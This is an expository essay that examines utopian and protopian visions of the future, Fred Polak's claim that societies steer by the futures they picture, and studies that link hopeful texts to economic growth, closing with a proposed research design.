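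Carlsmith thinks humanity should spend little time now working out what utopia would look like, and should leave that to wiser successors while protecting their chance to build it. For now, he thinks a general sense of how much is at stake is enough. A concrete picture can still help people connect emotionally with a better world or compare political arrangements, as long as nobody mistakes it for the best possible world.

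Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research center on the future of intelligence, sees a more urgent need for visions of utopia. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that if AI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want. He calls for a pragmatic, humble and hopeful utopianism, informed by lessons from the upheavals of the twentieth century. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. The platform says that its essays do not represent Google's official view. Cave's position is close to viatopia because he is interested in how AI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing, and those conditions can be in place before people agree on what to do with them.

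In *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, McManus (2026) finds a similar attitude on the left. Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the "cookshops of the future", but McManus replies that the best utopians offer hope without guarantees.

### Popper's objection to blueprints

Karl Popper made the classic case against utopian planning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A utopian planner must first choose an ideal society, because every later step is supposed to lead to it. But no scientific method can show which ideal is right, so planners who disagree and cannot persuade one another will end up using force. Rebuilding a whole society also takes decades and hurts many people. The planners will be tempted to silence complaints, and if they do, they will lose the information they need to discover their mistakes.

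Popper preferred what he called piecemeal social engineering. He argued that reformers should fight the worst existing evils, which people can agree on more easily than on an ideal, through changes small enough to observe and reverse.

Protopia escapes most of this objection because it has no final plan and allows for new problems at each step. But Popper wanted reformers to start with the people who suffer most, whereas Kelly's test is whether the good slightly exceeds the bad. A society could pass that test even if the same group bore all the losses every year. A protopian can avoid this by requiring that the worst-off gain too.

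Piecemeal reform also depends on people having time to notice mistakes and undo them. MacAskill wants more than protopia because superintelligence may change society too fast for people to fix problems as they arise. If a few early decisions, such as who controls the most powerful AI, turn out to be permanent, people won't be able to try again after getting them wrong.

Viatopia is a good answer to Popper on this point, because many of its proposals would help keep mistakes correctable. Temporary institutions and safeguards against autocracy would fit easily into his program. The danger comes from combining viatopia with the claim that nearly all value lies in a small set of futures. Someone who believes a eutopia is worth a 40% risk of extinction could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and Popper feared this kind of reasoning. Viatopia avoids his objection only if its supporters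 also limit what anyone may do to bring it about.

### Desirable to whom?

People who agree that the present world is deeply flawed often disagree completely about why. Forethought lists several moral views, each of which implies that the present world is a catastrophe. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith, opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers. Wealth and better technology would not settle these disputes. Some environmentalists would want humanity to leave other star systems untouched forever, while people who think flourishing lives improve a barren planet would see that as a waste of nearly everything.

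A writer can respond by leaving room for many ways of life. Esty's example is *Terra Ignota*, a series of novels by the historian Ada Palmer set in the 2450s. Flying cars let people live in Lagos and commute to Tokyo, and few work more than 20 hours a week. People form voluntary associations and choose their own values, but elections still go wrong and marriages still fail. This pluralism works well for disagreements about how to live one's own life but badly for disputes about who deserves protection. If one association thinks digital workers are conscious and another owns millions of them, letting each follow its own values decides the matter in the owners' favor.

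Viatopia postpones such disputes so that people can think them through, but people still have to agree to wait. The forum post *Viatopia and Buy-In* is optimistic that they will, because most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have enough and do not insist on the best possible outcome. Advanced AI could create enough wealth for society to satisfy them easily and still keep improving. That is a good reason to expect little resistance. But the citizens in the hard case are satisfied too, and their contentment gives them no reason to question their constitution. Broad consent makes a vision more legitimate among those who can give it, but nobody asked the digital workers for theirs.

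Who describes a desirable future also matters. Tveit asks what an African equivalent of More's *Utopia* would look like, and points to Felwine Sarr's *Afrotopia*, an essay that calls for a utopian philosophy of African self-reinvention. Tveit reads More as writing for people who were trying to organize. If that reading is right, a society's picture of a good future should come at least partly from the people who will have to build it.

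AI systems now help people describe desirable futures, and they may narrow the range of futures that people consider. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, start from the psychological idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that a thing offers a particular person. A flight of stairs offers a way up to most people, but not to someone in a wheelchair. Stories and images similarly offer possibilities for the imagination. A future that people have often seen described comes to mind more easily, and so seems more likely and more worth pursuing. Fazelpour and Magnani call it an "aspirational harm" when AI output distorts or reduces the available stories and images so much that people can no longer imagine possibilities relevant to them.

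Novels and advertisements can do this too, but Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to worry more about AI. Chatbots adapt to each user in private conversations, so other people cannot criticize the ideals they present the way they could criticize those in a television program. AI is also changing how writers, advertisers and therapists work, which affects even people who never use a chatbot. Finally, a few companies control the systems that help produce a growing share of this material.

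Fazelpour and Magnani make a conceptual argument and do not measure whether anyone's hopes have narrowed. They also argue that the same output can affect people differently. A college advertisement may present a fulfilling career, but whether a reader pursues it depends on education, money and support from others. To find out whether chatbots narrow people's hopes, researchers would have to compare the futures people describe with and without a chatbot's help.

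## The claim that societies steer by the futures they picture

The steering claim holds that societies move toward the futures they picture and cannot steer toward those they cannot picture. Its main source is *The Image of the Future*, in which the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak made the fullest argument for it. A narrower range of imagined futures would do the most harm if the claim is true.

### Polak's thesis

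Polak (1907–1985) was a company director, government adviser and politician as well as a scholar, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Polak, Fred* describes him as a pioneer of futures studies. He was Jewish and survived the war by hiding for years in the Netherlands. In *Futurology and the Imaging Capacity of the West* (1970), his English translator, the peace researcher Elise Boulding, writes that he began the book in The Hague in 1951 with a sense of extreme urgency. Many of Europe's great thinkers had died or gone underground, and he wanted to warn his colleagues that the West was losing its ability to picture the future. The book came out in Dutch in 1955, under a title meaning "The Future Is Past Time", and in English in 1961.

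In Polak's account, people live in two worlds at once, the present and an imagined future. Comparing the two lets them see the present differently and change what they do. He uses "image of the future" to mean a picture of the time to come that a society shares. Polak thought the imagined future draws the present toward it, even as the past and present shape the future in the way most people assume.

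His first examples are the Hebrew prophets' promise that Israel would rise again and the kingdom of heaven that Jesus preached. He then goes through Western history, including classical Greece, the Renaissance, the Reformation, the Enlightenment and the rise of parliamentary democracy. He argues that positive images of the future preceded and accompanied each of these transformations and guided the people who carried it out.

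*Pull of the Future*, a chapter of a master's thesis, describes the features Polak attributes to images of the future. They begin with a small elite and reach everyone else through legends, myths and art. They express a society's ideal values, and their power is more emotional and spiritual than rational. They also eliminate themselves, because a successful image changes the society that held it. For example, campaigners for universal suffrage pictured a country in which every adult could vote. Once every adult can vote, that picture describes the present, and people who want further change need a new one.

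Polak was alarmed because he believed this renewal had stopped. He thought the West had lost its images of the future without replacing them, and that nothing like this had happened in three thousand years. According to his theory, this was extremely dangerous, because once a society's image of the future decays, "the culture does not long survive".

Polak's central generalization is that the rise and fall of images of the future "precedes or accompanies the rise ...". An image that precedes a culture's rise might be a cause of it, but one that only accompanies the rise might be a result, as confidence is often a result of success. Both might also result from something else, such as the printing press. Polak's wording fits all three possibilities, so historical evidence for it does not show which is true.

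Polak's book won an award from the Council of Europe, and politicians and business people received it more warmly than philosophers did. *Pull of the Future* objects that Polak reached his thesis through philosophy rather than empirical study, and tended to look for evidence that supported it. The chapter also cites two later scholars. Dennis Morgan argues that the image of the future as a force pulling society forward is a modern idea, tied to the belief in progress, which would make much of Polak's ancient and medieval history anachronistic. Ruud van der Helm reads the book as a manifesto for an active cultural policy.

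### Five assumptions

The steering claim combines five assumptions, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. Societies share images of the future.
2. Vigorous images come before periods of flourishing.
3. The images help cause the flourishing.
4. People can make new images on purpose.
5. A society without an image cannot steer.

Large societies rarely share one image of the future. Pew's February survey, for instance, found that Americans disagree about whether AI will do society more harm than good. Polak could reply that an image needs only a creative minority to start it. But if a minority is also enough to bring that future about, the claim is about what powerful people picture, and a writer who wants to change the future should try to reach them before the general public.

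It is hard to judge from Polak's cases whether vigorous images of the future precede flourishing, because he started with famous periods of change and looked for the images that went with them. A fair test would start with the images and count how many were followed by flourishing. It would have to include New Harmony, the ideal community founded in Indiana in 1825 by the industrialist Robert Owen, which fell apart in about two years, and Nazi Germany, whose leaders had a vivid and highly emotional picture of a thousand-year empire. A defender of Polak's claim could exclude the Nazi picture because it was evil, but would then need a way to tell good images from bad ones without looking at their results.

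Timing makes the claim even harder to test. Polak compared images of the future to time bombs, whose makers have little control over when they go off. The Christian image of the kingdom of heaven spread through the Roman Empire while the western half weakened and collapsed. Crediting that image with the later achievements of medieval Europe requires allowing a delay of several hundred years, and with delays that long, almost any image will be followed by some flourishing culture.

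A hopeful image of the future may come before a period of growth without causing it. People whose lives are improving have good reason to expect more improvement, and a rich society can pay more artists and architects to picture it. Hope may then be an early sign of growth that is already under way. Determining whether hope causes growth or only reflects it would take data on many societies over time, not just a few well-chosen episodes.

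Polak's warning offers a rough test of cause and effect. If the West had no images of the future in the early 1950s, and a culture needs them, decline should have followed. Instead, output per person in Western Europe grew by about 4% a year from 1950 to 1973, the fastest sustained growth in its history. No evidence could refute a defender who says the decline is still to come but doesn't say when. More likely, Polak missed the images around him. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority, as a first step toward a European federation. If an expert on images could overlook that one, anyone would find it hard to tell when a society lacks them.

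A picture of the future made on purpose can influence what a society does. In 1942 the British economist William Beveridge published an official report describing a country in which social insurance would protect everyone from poverty. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies during the war, and the government elected in 1945 turned much of it into law. This one success doesn't show how often such pictures work, and Beveridge had advantages that most writers of visions lack, such as an official commission, a detailed plan and readers who remembered the unemployment of the 1930s.

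### Steering without a destination

The last assumption, that a society cannot steer without an image of the future, is the most ambitious and the easiest to refute. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom wrote that officials make policy by comparing a few options that differ slightly from what already exists, trying one, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. They rarely choose a goal first and then look for the best way to reach it.

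Lindblom pointed out that people can agree on a policy while wanting different things from it. Some American liberals supported more generous public pensions to strengthen the welfare state, while some conservatives supported them to weaken unions' demands for private pensions. If Congress had first had to agree on a picture of the good society, it might never have expanded them.

Lindblom's officials resemble Popper's piecemeal reformers, and the history of refrigerators shows how much their method can achieve. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) tells most of this history in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. Decades later, scientists found that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed to replace them in the Montreal Protocol of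 1987, with the support of Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, which had started looking for substitutes more than ten years earlier. Many of the replacements, called HFCs, turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. At each step people were trying to escape a harm they had identified, and they could do so without picturing an ideal society.

Aviation has improved in a similar way. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, as manufacturers and airlines learned from crashes. He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

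Steering by correction still needs some idea of what to avoid. The diplomats who negotiated the Montreal Protocol pictured a world with a damaged ozone layer, and Nielsen thinks the worse humanity expects a threat to be, the better it responds. Pictures of the future therefore matter here too, but the useful ones are warnings, so supporters of positive visions cannot count every success of foresight as evidence that hopeful ones work.

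The method works badly when harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people, as it was with asbestos. It also requires mistakes that people can survive. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers expected a blast of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. Correcting the calculation for later bombs could not help the people whom the fallout had already reached. MacAskill worries that early decisions on superintelligence could be mistakes of this kind.

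Small improvements can also lead to a dead end. A hiker in thick fog can reach the top of a hill by always stepping upward, but it may be a low hill next to a mountain. To reach the mountain, the hiker has to walk downhill first, and has no reason to unless they know the mountain is there. Some projects are like this. Half a moon rocket is of very little use, so engineers could not have reached the Moon through a series of steps that were each useful on their own.

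### How a picture can change what people do

In *Why Imagine The Future?*, Boulding proposed a simple mechanism for Polak's theory, in which images inspire people's intentions, and the daily choices of families, businesses and nations then move them toward what they imagine. This is plausible for one person who wants to become a doctor, but less so for a society, because individual plans can add up to something nobody planned. For example, if a million families each picture a house on a quiet road outside the city, and all of them get one, their traffic will make those roads busy.

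A better mechanism has to explain why one person's picture of the future changes what other people do. The sociologist Robert Merton described one in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, customers of a sound bank hear a rumor that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. The rumor was false at first, but people made it true by believing it. Merton also noted that a prediction can defeat itself, as when a warning leads people to prevent a disaster.

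The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the public has more power over AI than it realizes. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) argues that technology executives' predictions can fulfill themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. An executive who calls a product inevitable is also selling it, and customers can refuse to buy, as they did with earlier glasses that recorded what the wearer saw. But her argument works better for consumer products than for weapons or research, where a few governments and companies can go ahead even if the public doesn't believe the predictions.

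Investors need shared expectations even more than bank customers do. The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *Imagined Futures* (2016) that investors cannot calculate the odds for something new, because it has no track record. They rely on what he calls fictional expectations, stories about the future that they treat as true when making decisions. When many investors rely on the same story, each has reason to expect the others to invest too.

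A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 firms are considering a new industry. Entering costs a firm 1 and returns 3 if at least 60 firms enter, or nothing if fewer do. If *p* is the chance that enough others will enter, a firm's expected gain is 3*p* − 1, so it should enter only if *p* is above one third.

| What every firm believes | Expected gain from entering | What the firms do | Result |
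|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance that enough others will enter | −0.4 | Stay out | No industry |
| 40% chance that enough others will enter | +0.2 | Enter | The industry exists |

A picture that raises everyone's estimate from 20% to 40% creates the industry without changing the technology. But pictures have limits. If the technology cannot work, all 100 firms will lose their money however much they believe in it. If a firm would profit whatever the others did, it doesn't need a shared picture. A picture that raises the estimate from 5% to 25% has no effect.

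Governments can build pictures of the future into their institutions. In a 2009 study of nuclear power, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for shared ideas of social life that nations express in their scientific and technological projects. They found that American officials presented nuclear power as a danger that a responsible government could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Each idea affected what the public debated and what the state thought it had to prove. The comparison is good evidence that countries can picture the same technology differently, but weaker evidence that these pictures caused their policies, because South Korea has very little fuel of its own and would have had a strong motive to build reactors anyway.

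The most specific mechanism concerns imagined technologies. Nielsen uses the term "hyper-entity" for an imagined future object or class of objects, such as a city on Mars, a space elevator or a mind running on a computer. Lasers, contraceptive pills and flying machines were hyper-entities before they were invented. A mythical dragon is not a hyper-entity because nobody expects one to exist in the future, but a genetically engineered dragon would be.

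Nielsen's main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn to do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. When he wrote in 2024, hundreds of people at certain San Francisco parties had organized their lives around AGI, although it did not exist. They could start companies, raise money and divide up the work because they pictured roughly the same thing. He suggests that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would advance much faster if as many talented people believed in it. He thinks AGI would arrive much later if it became as unpopular as the Vietnam War.

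Nielsen's account differs from the better-known idea of hyperstition, the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land's term for ideas that make themselves real. Nielsen is interested in what the imagined object would do and how, rather than in how belief spreads, which is Land's interest. Nielsen thinks many of the most important hyper-entities came from what he calls vision papers, which explore a possibility without offering data or the usual kinds of results. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence is one. His impression, which he says he has not studied in detail, is that ideas usually pass from basic science, sometimes through science fiction, to researchers or hobbyists and then to startups, with professional futurists playing a smaller part. If he is right, people who set out to picture futures need to know a great deal about what they are picturing.

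In *Michael Nielsen on Hyper-entities, Tools for Thought, and Wise Optimism* (2025), an interview on The Existential Hope Podcast, Nielsen discusses how imagined technologies, or hyper-entities, affect what gets money, who works together and what feels possible. The program has since collected examples in *Hyper-Entities*, for which Petrini and Erkers chose 39 from more than 300 candidates. They define a hyper-entity as a future system that is already reorganizing coordination, investment and narrative. Because this definition includes only technologies that have already had an effect, the collection cannot show how often imagined technologies have one. Finding out would require following a large set of proposals from the start, including those that were later forgotten.

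People can also picture a machine without picturing the society around it. Engineers can agree on what AGI would do without having thought about how people would earn a living after it arrived. Most of Nielsen's examples of hyper-entities are technologies, but he also includes prediction markets and world government, and he counts international law among those that people went on to create. Someone who hopes to influence institutions through this mechanism would therefore do better to describe a particular institution, with its powers and procedures, than a happy world in general.

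### Three hard cases

The Apollo program is the best case for the claim that societies steer by the futures they picture. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The goal was easy to picture, it had a deadline, and everyone would know whether the country had met it. At the peak, NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget and some 400,000 people worked on the program. Two astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

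Reaching the Moon took more than a picture of the journey. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had described journeys to the Moon in *Collier's* magazine nine years before Kennedy's speech, but Congress had not paid for one. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first human into orbit, which gave American leaders a reason to want a victory in space. After the landing, NASA's planners pictured a lunar base and a journey to Mars in the 1980s just as vividly, but President Richard Nixon declined to fund them.

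Not all Americans shared the picture of the future behind Apollo, and polls in the 1960s usually found that most did not think the program was worth its cost. Apollo is strong evidence that people need a picture to carry out certain projects, since a Moon landing requires deliberate planning, but it also shows that a determined government can carry one out without broad enthusiasm.

In October 1961, five months after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet Communist Party adopted a program with its own picture of the future. The party promised that the present generation would live under communism. The Soviet Union would overtake the United States in output per person by 1970 and lay the foundations of a communist society by 1980. It had done neither when it dissolved in 1991.

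The Soviet picture of the future did move people. Lenin had made electric power part of the idea of communism, and the electrification plan of 1920 reached most of its main targets by the early 1930s. The state also turned a largely peasant country into an industrial one, but its leaders forced farmers onto collective farms, which contributed to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. When the 1937 census found far fewer people than Stalin had claimed, the government suppressed the results and arrested the statisticians in charge. By then the picture had given leaders a reason to ignore what was happening. Engineers could test a power station, but the Party had no comparable test for communism and punished people who reported that it was failing.

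The industrial revolution is the hardest case for Polak, because it transformed the world though almost nobody had pictured it beforehand. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine of 1712 to pump water out of mines. Later engineers made it more efficient, adapted it to drive machinery and put it on rails, mostly to solve immediate problems. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith explained how dividing up the work in a pin factory raised output, but he expected a country's growth to reach a limit eventually. Detailed pictures of industrial society became common only after industry had arrived.

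A defender of Polak could point to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a story from the 1620s about an island with a large research institute, which helped inspire the founders of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that one cause of the industrial revolution was the belief, promoted by Bacon, that knowledge of nature could improve material life. This may well be right, but the belief gave people only a direction, much like Kelly's protopia. It did not include the factories, coal smoke and crowded cities that followed. If an image that general counts, nearly every society has one, and the claim that a society cannot steer without an image loses most of its content.

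People also suffered from what they had failed to picture. Children worked long hours in British textile mills for decades before the Factory Act of 1833 created inspectors to enforce limits. Better foresight might have brought such laws sooner, though the mill owners who opposed them knew what was happening in their own mills. A society can therefore go through a change as large as the one transformative AI would bring, and become much richer, without having pictured the outcome. But the British had decades to notice and correct the damage.

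### Which versions survive

The strong version of the steering claim, that a society needs a shared positive picture of the future to flourish and cannot steer without one, is false as a general rule. The industrial revolution made societies richer without such a picture, and governments protected the ozone layer by steering away from a harm. The strong claim holds only for projects that have no useful halfway point and need many people to commit before anyone benefits, such as the Apollo program. A new international body to govern superintelligence could be another example, since it would achieve little until the states with the most advanced AI had joined, and those states would want to know what they were joining.

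The weak steering claim is that a picture can make the future it describes more likely. The mechanisms that Merton, Beckert and Nielsen describe give good reason to believe this, provided that the future is possible and that people with money or authority find the picture credible enough to act on. They also have to keep checking the results against the picture, as Apollo's engineers did and Soviet leaders did not.

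The weak claim applies to bad futures as well as good ones, because investors can coordinate on a harmful technology as easily as on a useful one. It applies to warnings only in reverse, since people who believe a warning try to prevent what it predicts. Supporters of positive visions therefore have to show that a hopeful picture gets people to do something valuable that a credible warning would not. Projects like Apollo are the best candidates for this, because knowing what to avoid does not tell people what to build.

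## Evidence from books, newspapers and national growth

A fair test of the steering claim needs evidence from many societies, not just famous cases such as Apollo. The studies that come closest use texts, because researchers can't interview people from periods such as the 1920s. They measure themes, vocabulary or tone, which are easier to count than images of the future, and most use economic growth as the outcome.

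### Achievement in children's stories

In *The Achieving Society* (1961), the American psychologist McClelland tested whether countries whose children read more stories about achievement later grew faster. He studied the "need for achievement", the desire to do something better, faster or with less effort. He expected people with a strong need for achievement to become entrepreneurs, and countries with many such people to prosper.

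He took 21 stories per country from second- to fourth-grade schoolbooks, covering 23 countries around 1925 and 40 around 1950. His team picked the stories without reading them and changed the names of people and towns so the coders could not tell where a story came from. A story earned points if its characters cared about doing something well, and more points for details such as obstacles or feelings about success.

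McClelland measured growth mainly by electricity production, because estimates of national income were poor. Countries that started with more electricity also tended to add more, so he compared each country's gain with the typical gain for its starting level. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Stories from about | Growth measured | Correlation |
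|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Income, 1925–1950 | 0.25 |
| 1925 | Electricity, 1929–1950 | 0.53 |
| 1925 | Electricity, 1929–1950, allowing for war damage | 0.37 |
| 1950 | Electricity, 1929–1950 | 0.03 |
| 1950 | Electricity, 1952–1958 | 0.43 |

If growth made people write ambitious stories, the stories of 1950 should have matched the growth of the previous two decades. The last two rows show that they matched the growth of the next few years instead. The later sample was a real second test because it also included many poor countries and several communist ones.

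The result for income is much weaker, and with only 22 countries it could easily be due to chance. The Second World War is another problem because it did the most damage in countries with low scores, such as Belgium and the Netherlands. McClelland preferred not to adjust for this, partly because a country more interested in its economy might have stayed out of the war, as Sweden did. That argument is unconvincing for Belgium, which Germany invaded. He also conceded that with other assumptions "one could probably manage to destroy the correlation".

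It is unclear what the schoolbook scores measured. McClelland compared them with scores for stories that seven groups of students had written, and found no agreement (a correlation of −0.10). He concluded that the books might express "national aspirations" rather than anyone's private motives. He also doubted that the books affected economic growth by teaching children, since the eight-year-olds who read the 1950 books were only sixteen in 1958.

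National aspirations are closer to what Polak meant by an image of the future, but there is also a greater chance that a third factor caused both the aspirations and the growth. In many countries the same government approved the schoolbooks and planned the power stations. A government determined to industrialize could have changed both, even if the stories influenced nobody. This would also explain why the scores predicted electricity better than income.

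The schoolbooks were a poor guide to Japan's growth. Its 1950 stories scored well below average for achievement, yet its output per person grew by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973. McClelland did predict that Japan would soon do better than expected, but he based this on stories written by students in Osaka, which were full of achievement themes.

### Later tests of McClelland's result

Yandle (2011) writes in *I Think I Can! Does The Little Engine That Could Matter?* that later researchers "explored, denied, and buttressed" McClelland's finding. McClelland wrote in 1976 that his failure to control for other causes was one of his book's biggest weaknesses. By then Kenneth Southwood had collected data on 22 other characteristics of the countries in McClelland's 1950 sample, including education, population and political competition. Four correlated with growth. After he controlled for those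 four, the achievement scores still predicted growth, but the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Beugelsdijk and Smeets (2008), in *Entrepreneurial Culture and Economic Growth*, retested McClelland's link between ambition and growth more strictly, using generally accepted growth models as a benchmark, and found no support for it. Such models usually include investment, so if ambition raises growth by making people invest more, controlling for investment will hide part of its effect. Even so, a correlation that disappears when economists include the usual causes of growth is weak support for any theory about stories.

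Opinion surveys measure values more directly, but they have not settled the question. Granato, Inglehart and Leblang (1996), in *The Effect of Cultural Values on Economic Development*, found that positive attitudes toward achievement were associated with faster growth in 25 countries. But they used a survey from 1990 to explain growth between 1960 and 1989, as Hanson (2009) explains in *Cultural Values and Economic Growth*. People may have come to value achievement after seeing it rewarded for thirty years. *National Values And Economic Growth* (2005), which used data from the same survey program, reports that values associated with market success had no significant effect on growth.

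In *The Stories Children's Books Tell Us*, Engeser, Hollricher and Baumann (2013) made the timing clearer by following particular age groups. They scored the bestselling children's books of 1996 in seven German regions for achievement themes and compared them with school test results. The themes were only weakly related to the results of 15-year-olds in 2000, but strongly related to those of 15-year-olds in 2006, who had been about five when the books were popular. This is the pattern one would expect if the books influenced their readers.

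One would also expect this result if ambitious parents buy ambitious books and help with homework. The sample has another flaw, because Engeser and colleagues formed some of the regions by grouping states according to their test results. Their other prediction, that themes of power and friendship would correlate with youth crime rates, failed.

Engeser and colleagues also cite a 1962 study by Richard deCharms and Gerald Moeller, who found that achievement themes in American children's readers closely tracked the number of patents between 1810 and 1950. Two series that change slowly over 140 years can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so one country's history adds little evidence of a link.

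### The language of progress in English books

Joel Mokyr argues that a belief in useful knowledge helped start the industrial revolution. His theory is closer to the steering claim because it concerns what people thought the future could be. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) looked for that belief in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They measured how much each work used the language of science, religion or political economy (the forerunner of economics), and how strongly it expressed a belief in progress.

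They found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy became more oriented toward progress during the Enlightenment. Works that used industrial language were also more oriented toward progress from the eighteenth century on, especially if they combined science and political economy.

This fits Mokyr's theory well. It also fits the version of the steering claim in which a picture only has to reach a minority, because the hopeful language appeared among people writing about machines and trade. But it is hard to tell whether the hope came before the progress. An earlier version of the study (Almelhem and colleagues, 2023), which used 173,031 works, dated both the separation of science from religion and the optimism of industrial works to the seventeenth century. The published version dates both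 to the eighteenth.

That difference of a century matters because writers who became optimistic about industry in the 1700s may have been describing what they saw, while those who were optimistic in the 1600s were anticipating it. Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water by 1712, and cotton mills were spreading across northern England by the 1780s.

The three findings also concern language, not growth, and they come from one country that industrialized once. *Western society is shifting away from a culture of progress*, a thread from early 2024, cites the research in support of Mokyr and argues that the West is now losing the culture that made it rich. The thread also mentions two other explanations of Britain's rise, its institutions and its growing, denser population. Either could have produced both hopeful books and growth. Secure property, for instance, gives people reason to invest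 and to expect a better future. Comparing England with the Dutch Republic or France, which had many printers and scientists but industrialized later, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Hopeful words before bad years

Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014) found in *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses* that hopeful language came before economic decline. They scored texts with a word-counting program. Positive-emotion words and future-tense verbs raised a text's score, while negative-emotion words and past-tense verbs lowered it.

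In the first of their two studies, they scored 99 articles about the financial crisis from the business pages of *USA Today*, one from each week between August 2007 and June 2009. The more positive the article, the more the Dow Jones index of share prices tended to fall in the following week, with a correlation of −0.26. Tone therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in the index's weekly change. The relationship over a month was weaker and could have been due to chance.

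In the second study, researchers scored 21 inaugural addresses by American presidents from 1933 to 2009 for positivity. The more positive the speech, the worse output and employment tended to be over the next four years, with a correlation of −0.55.

Sevincer and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy imagining an idealized future prepare less for difficulties, work less hard and take more risks. Lower effort doesn't explain the newspaper result well, because a weekly fall in share prices comes from investors selling rather than employees working less hard. All 99 articles also come from a single crisis, so they can't show the effect of hopeful news in ordinary times.

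The inaugural addresses pose a different problem because a president who takes office in hard times has bad news to talk about and an economy with plenty of room to recover. Roosevelt's first address, in 1933, described lost savings and falling incomes near the bottom of the Depression. Sevincer and colleagues showed that the result holds without that speech, and that economic change over the previous four years did not predict a speech's tone. But they did not control for how bad conditions were when each speech was given, and unemployment can be high even if it has barely changed in four years. They acknowledge that the design cannot establish cause and effect.

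### Why the results seem to conflict

McClelland found that hopeful-sounding themes came before growth, while Sevincer and colleagues found that hopeful words came before decline. Both could be right, because they counted different things. Take two short texts:

- "Anna wanted to build a boat that did not leak. It sank twice and she was sad, but she found the hole and mended it."
- "We will all be happy."

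The first example would score high on McClelland's scale because Anna has a standard to meet, an obstacle and a way around it. It would score low on Sevincer and colleagues' scale because it is sad and in the past tense. The second example would score high on Sevincer and colleagues' scale and zero on McClelland's.

McClelland's more detailed results support this explanation. In both of his samples, achievement stories from fast-growing countries were more likely to mention obstacles than those from slower-growing countries (50% against 17% in 1925, and 44% against 33% in 1950). They were also more likely to show someone taking steps that worked, but hardly more likely to state a wish for success. Growth was associated with stories about overcoming difficulties, and had little to do with how cheerful the stories were.

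Neither scale measures an image of the future. A detailed description of a national health service, with its hospitals, staff and taxes, could score low on both. Polak's examples could too, since many Hebrew prophets mixed promises with threats of ruin.

The studies also mix ideals, which are what people want, with forecasts, which are what they expect. A government can aim for full employment while expecting a recession. In February 2009, an article that Sevincer and colleagues scored as positive described Rick Wagoner, the head of General Motors, as having an "unshakable belief that things will get better soon enough." The company filed for bankruptcy less than four months later. An overconfident forecast can cost investors money, but it isn't evidence that having an ideal is harmful.

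Small samples also make the results hard to interpret. With 21 speeches, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a relationship only if the true correlation is about 0.58 or more. Weaker relationships will reach significance only when they appear stronger than they are by chance. McClelland's correlation of 0.53 for 22 countries is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.78.

A third factor could produce correlations as large as any of these. Suppose a government's eagerness to modernize has a correlation of 0.7 with ambition in schoolbooks and 0.7 with growth. Even if the books have no effect on growth, their ambition will have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with it, which is close to what McClelland found.

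### A study that could separate the explanations

Growth is the wrong outcome for testing the steering claim, because a society that pictured quiet towns and long holidays might grow more slowly if it achieved them. A better study would check whether societies achieved the particular things they pictured. Researchers could list perhaps thirty goals, such as a national railway, universal secondary school or clean rivers, and measure each country's progress toward each one every ten years.

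Researchers would then read a fixed sample of newspapers, schoolbooks and parliamentary speeches from every country with usable records, including countries that stagnated. For each goal, coders would record separately whether a text describes it as desirable, predicts it, discusses how to get there, or just sounds cheerful. Coders should not know which country they are reading about. Language models could do the work cheaply, but their training data covers how most countries turned out, so researchers would have to remove names and dates and check that the models cannot infer them.

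The analysis would estimate an equation of this form:

progress toward a goal = *a* × picture + *b* × forecast + *c* × tone + country effect + goal effect

The country effect covers anything that helps or hurts all of a country's goals in a given decade, such as a war or an economic boom. The goal effect covers anything that makes one goal easier everywhere, such as cheaper steel for railways. If the steering claim is right, *a* will be above zero even after accounting for everything else in the equation.

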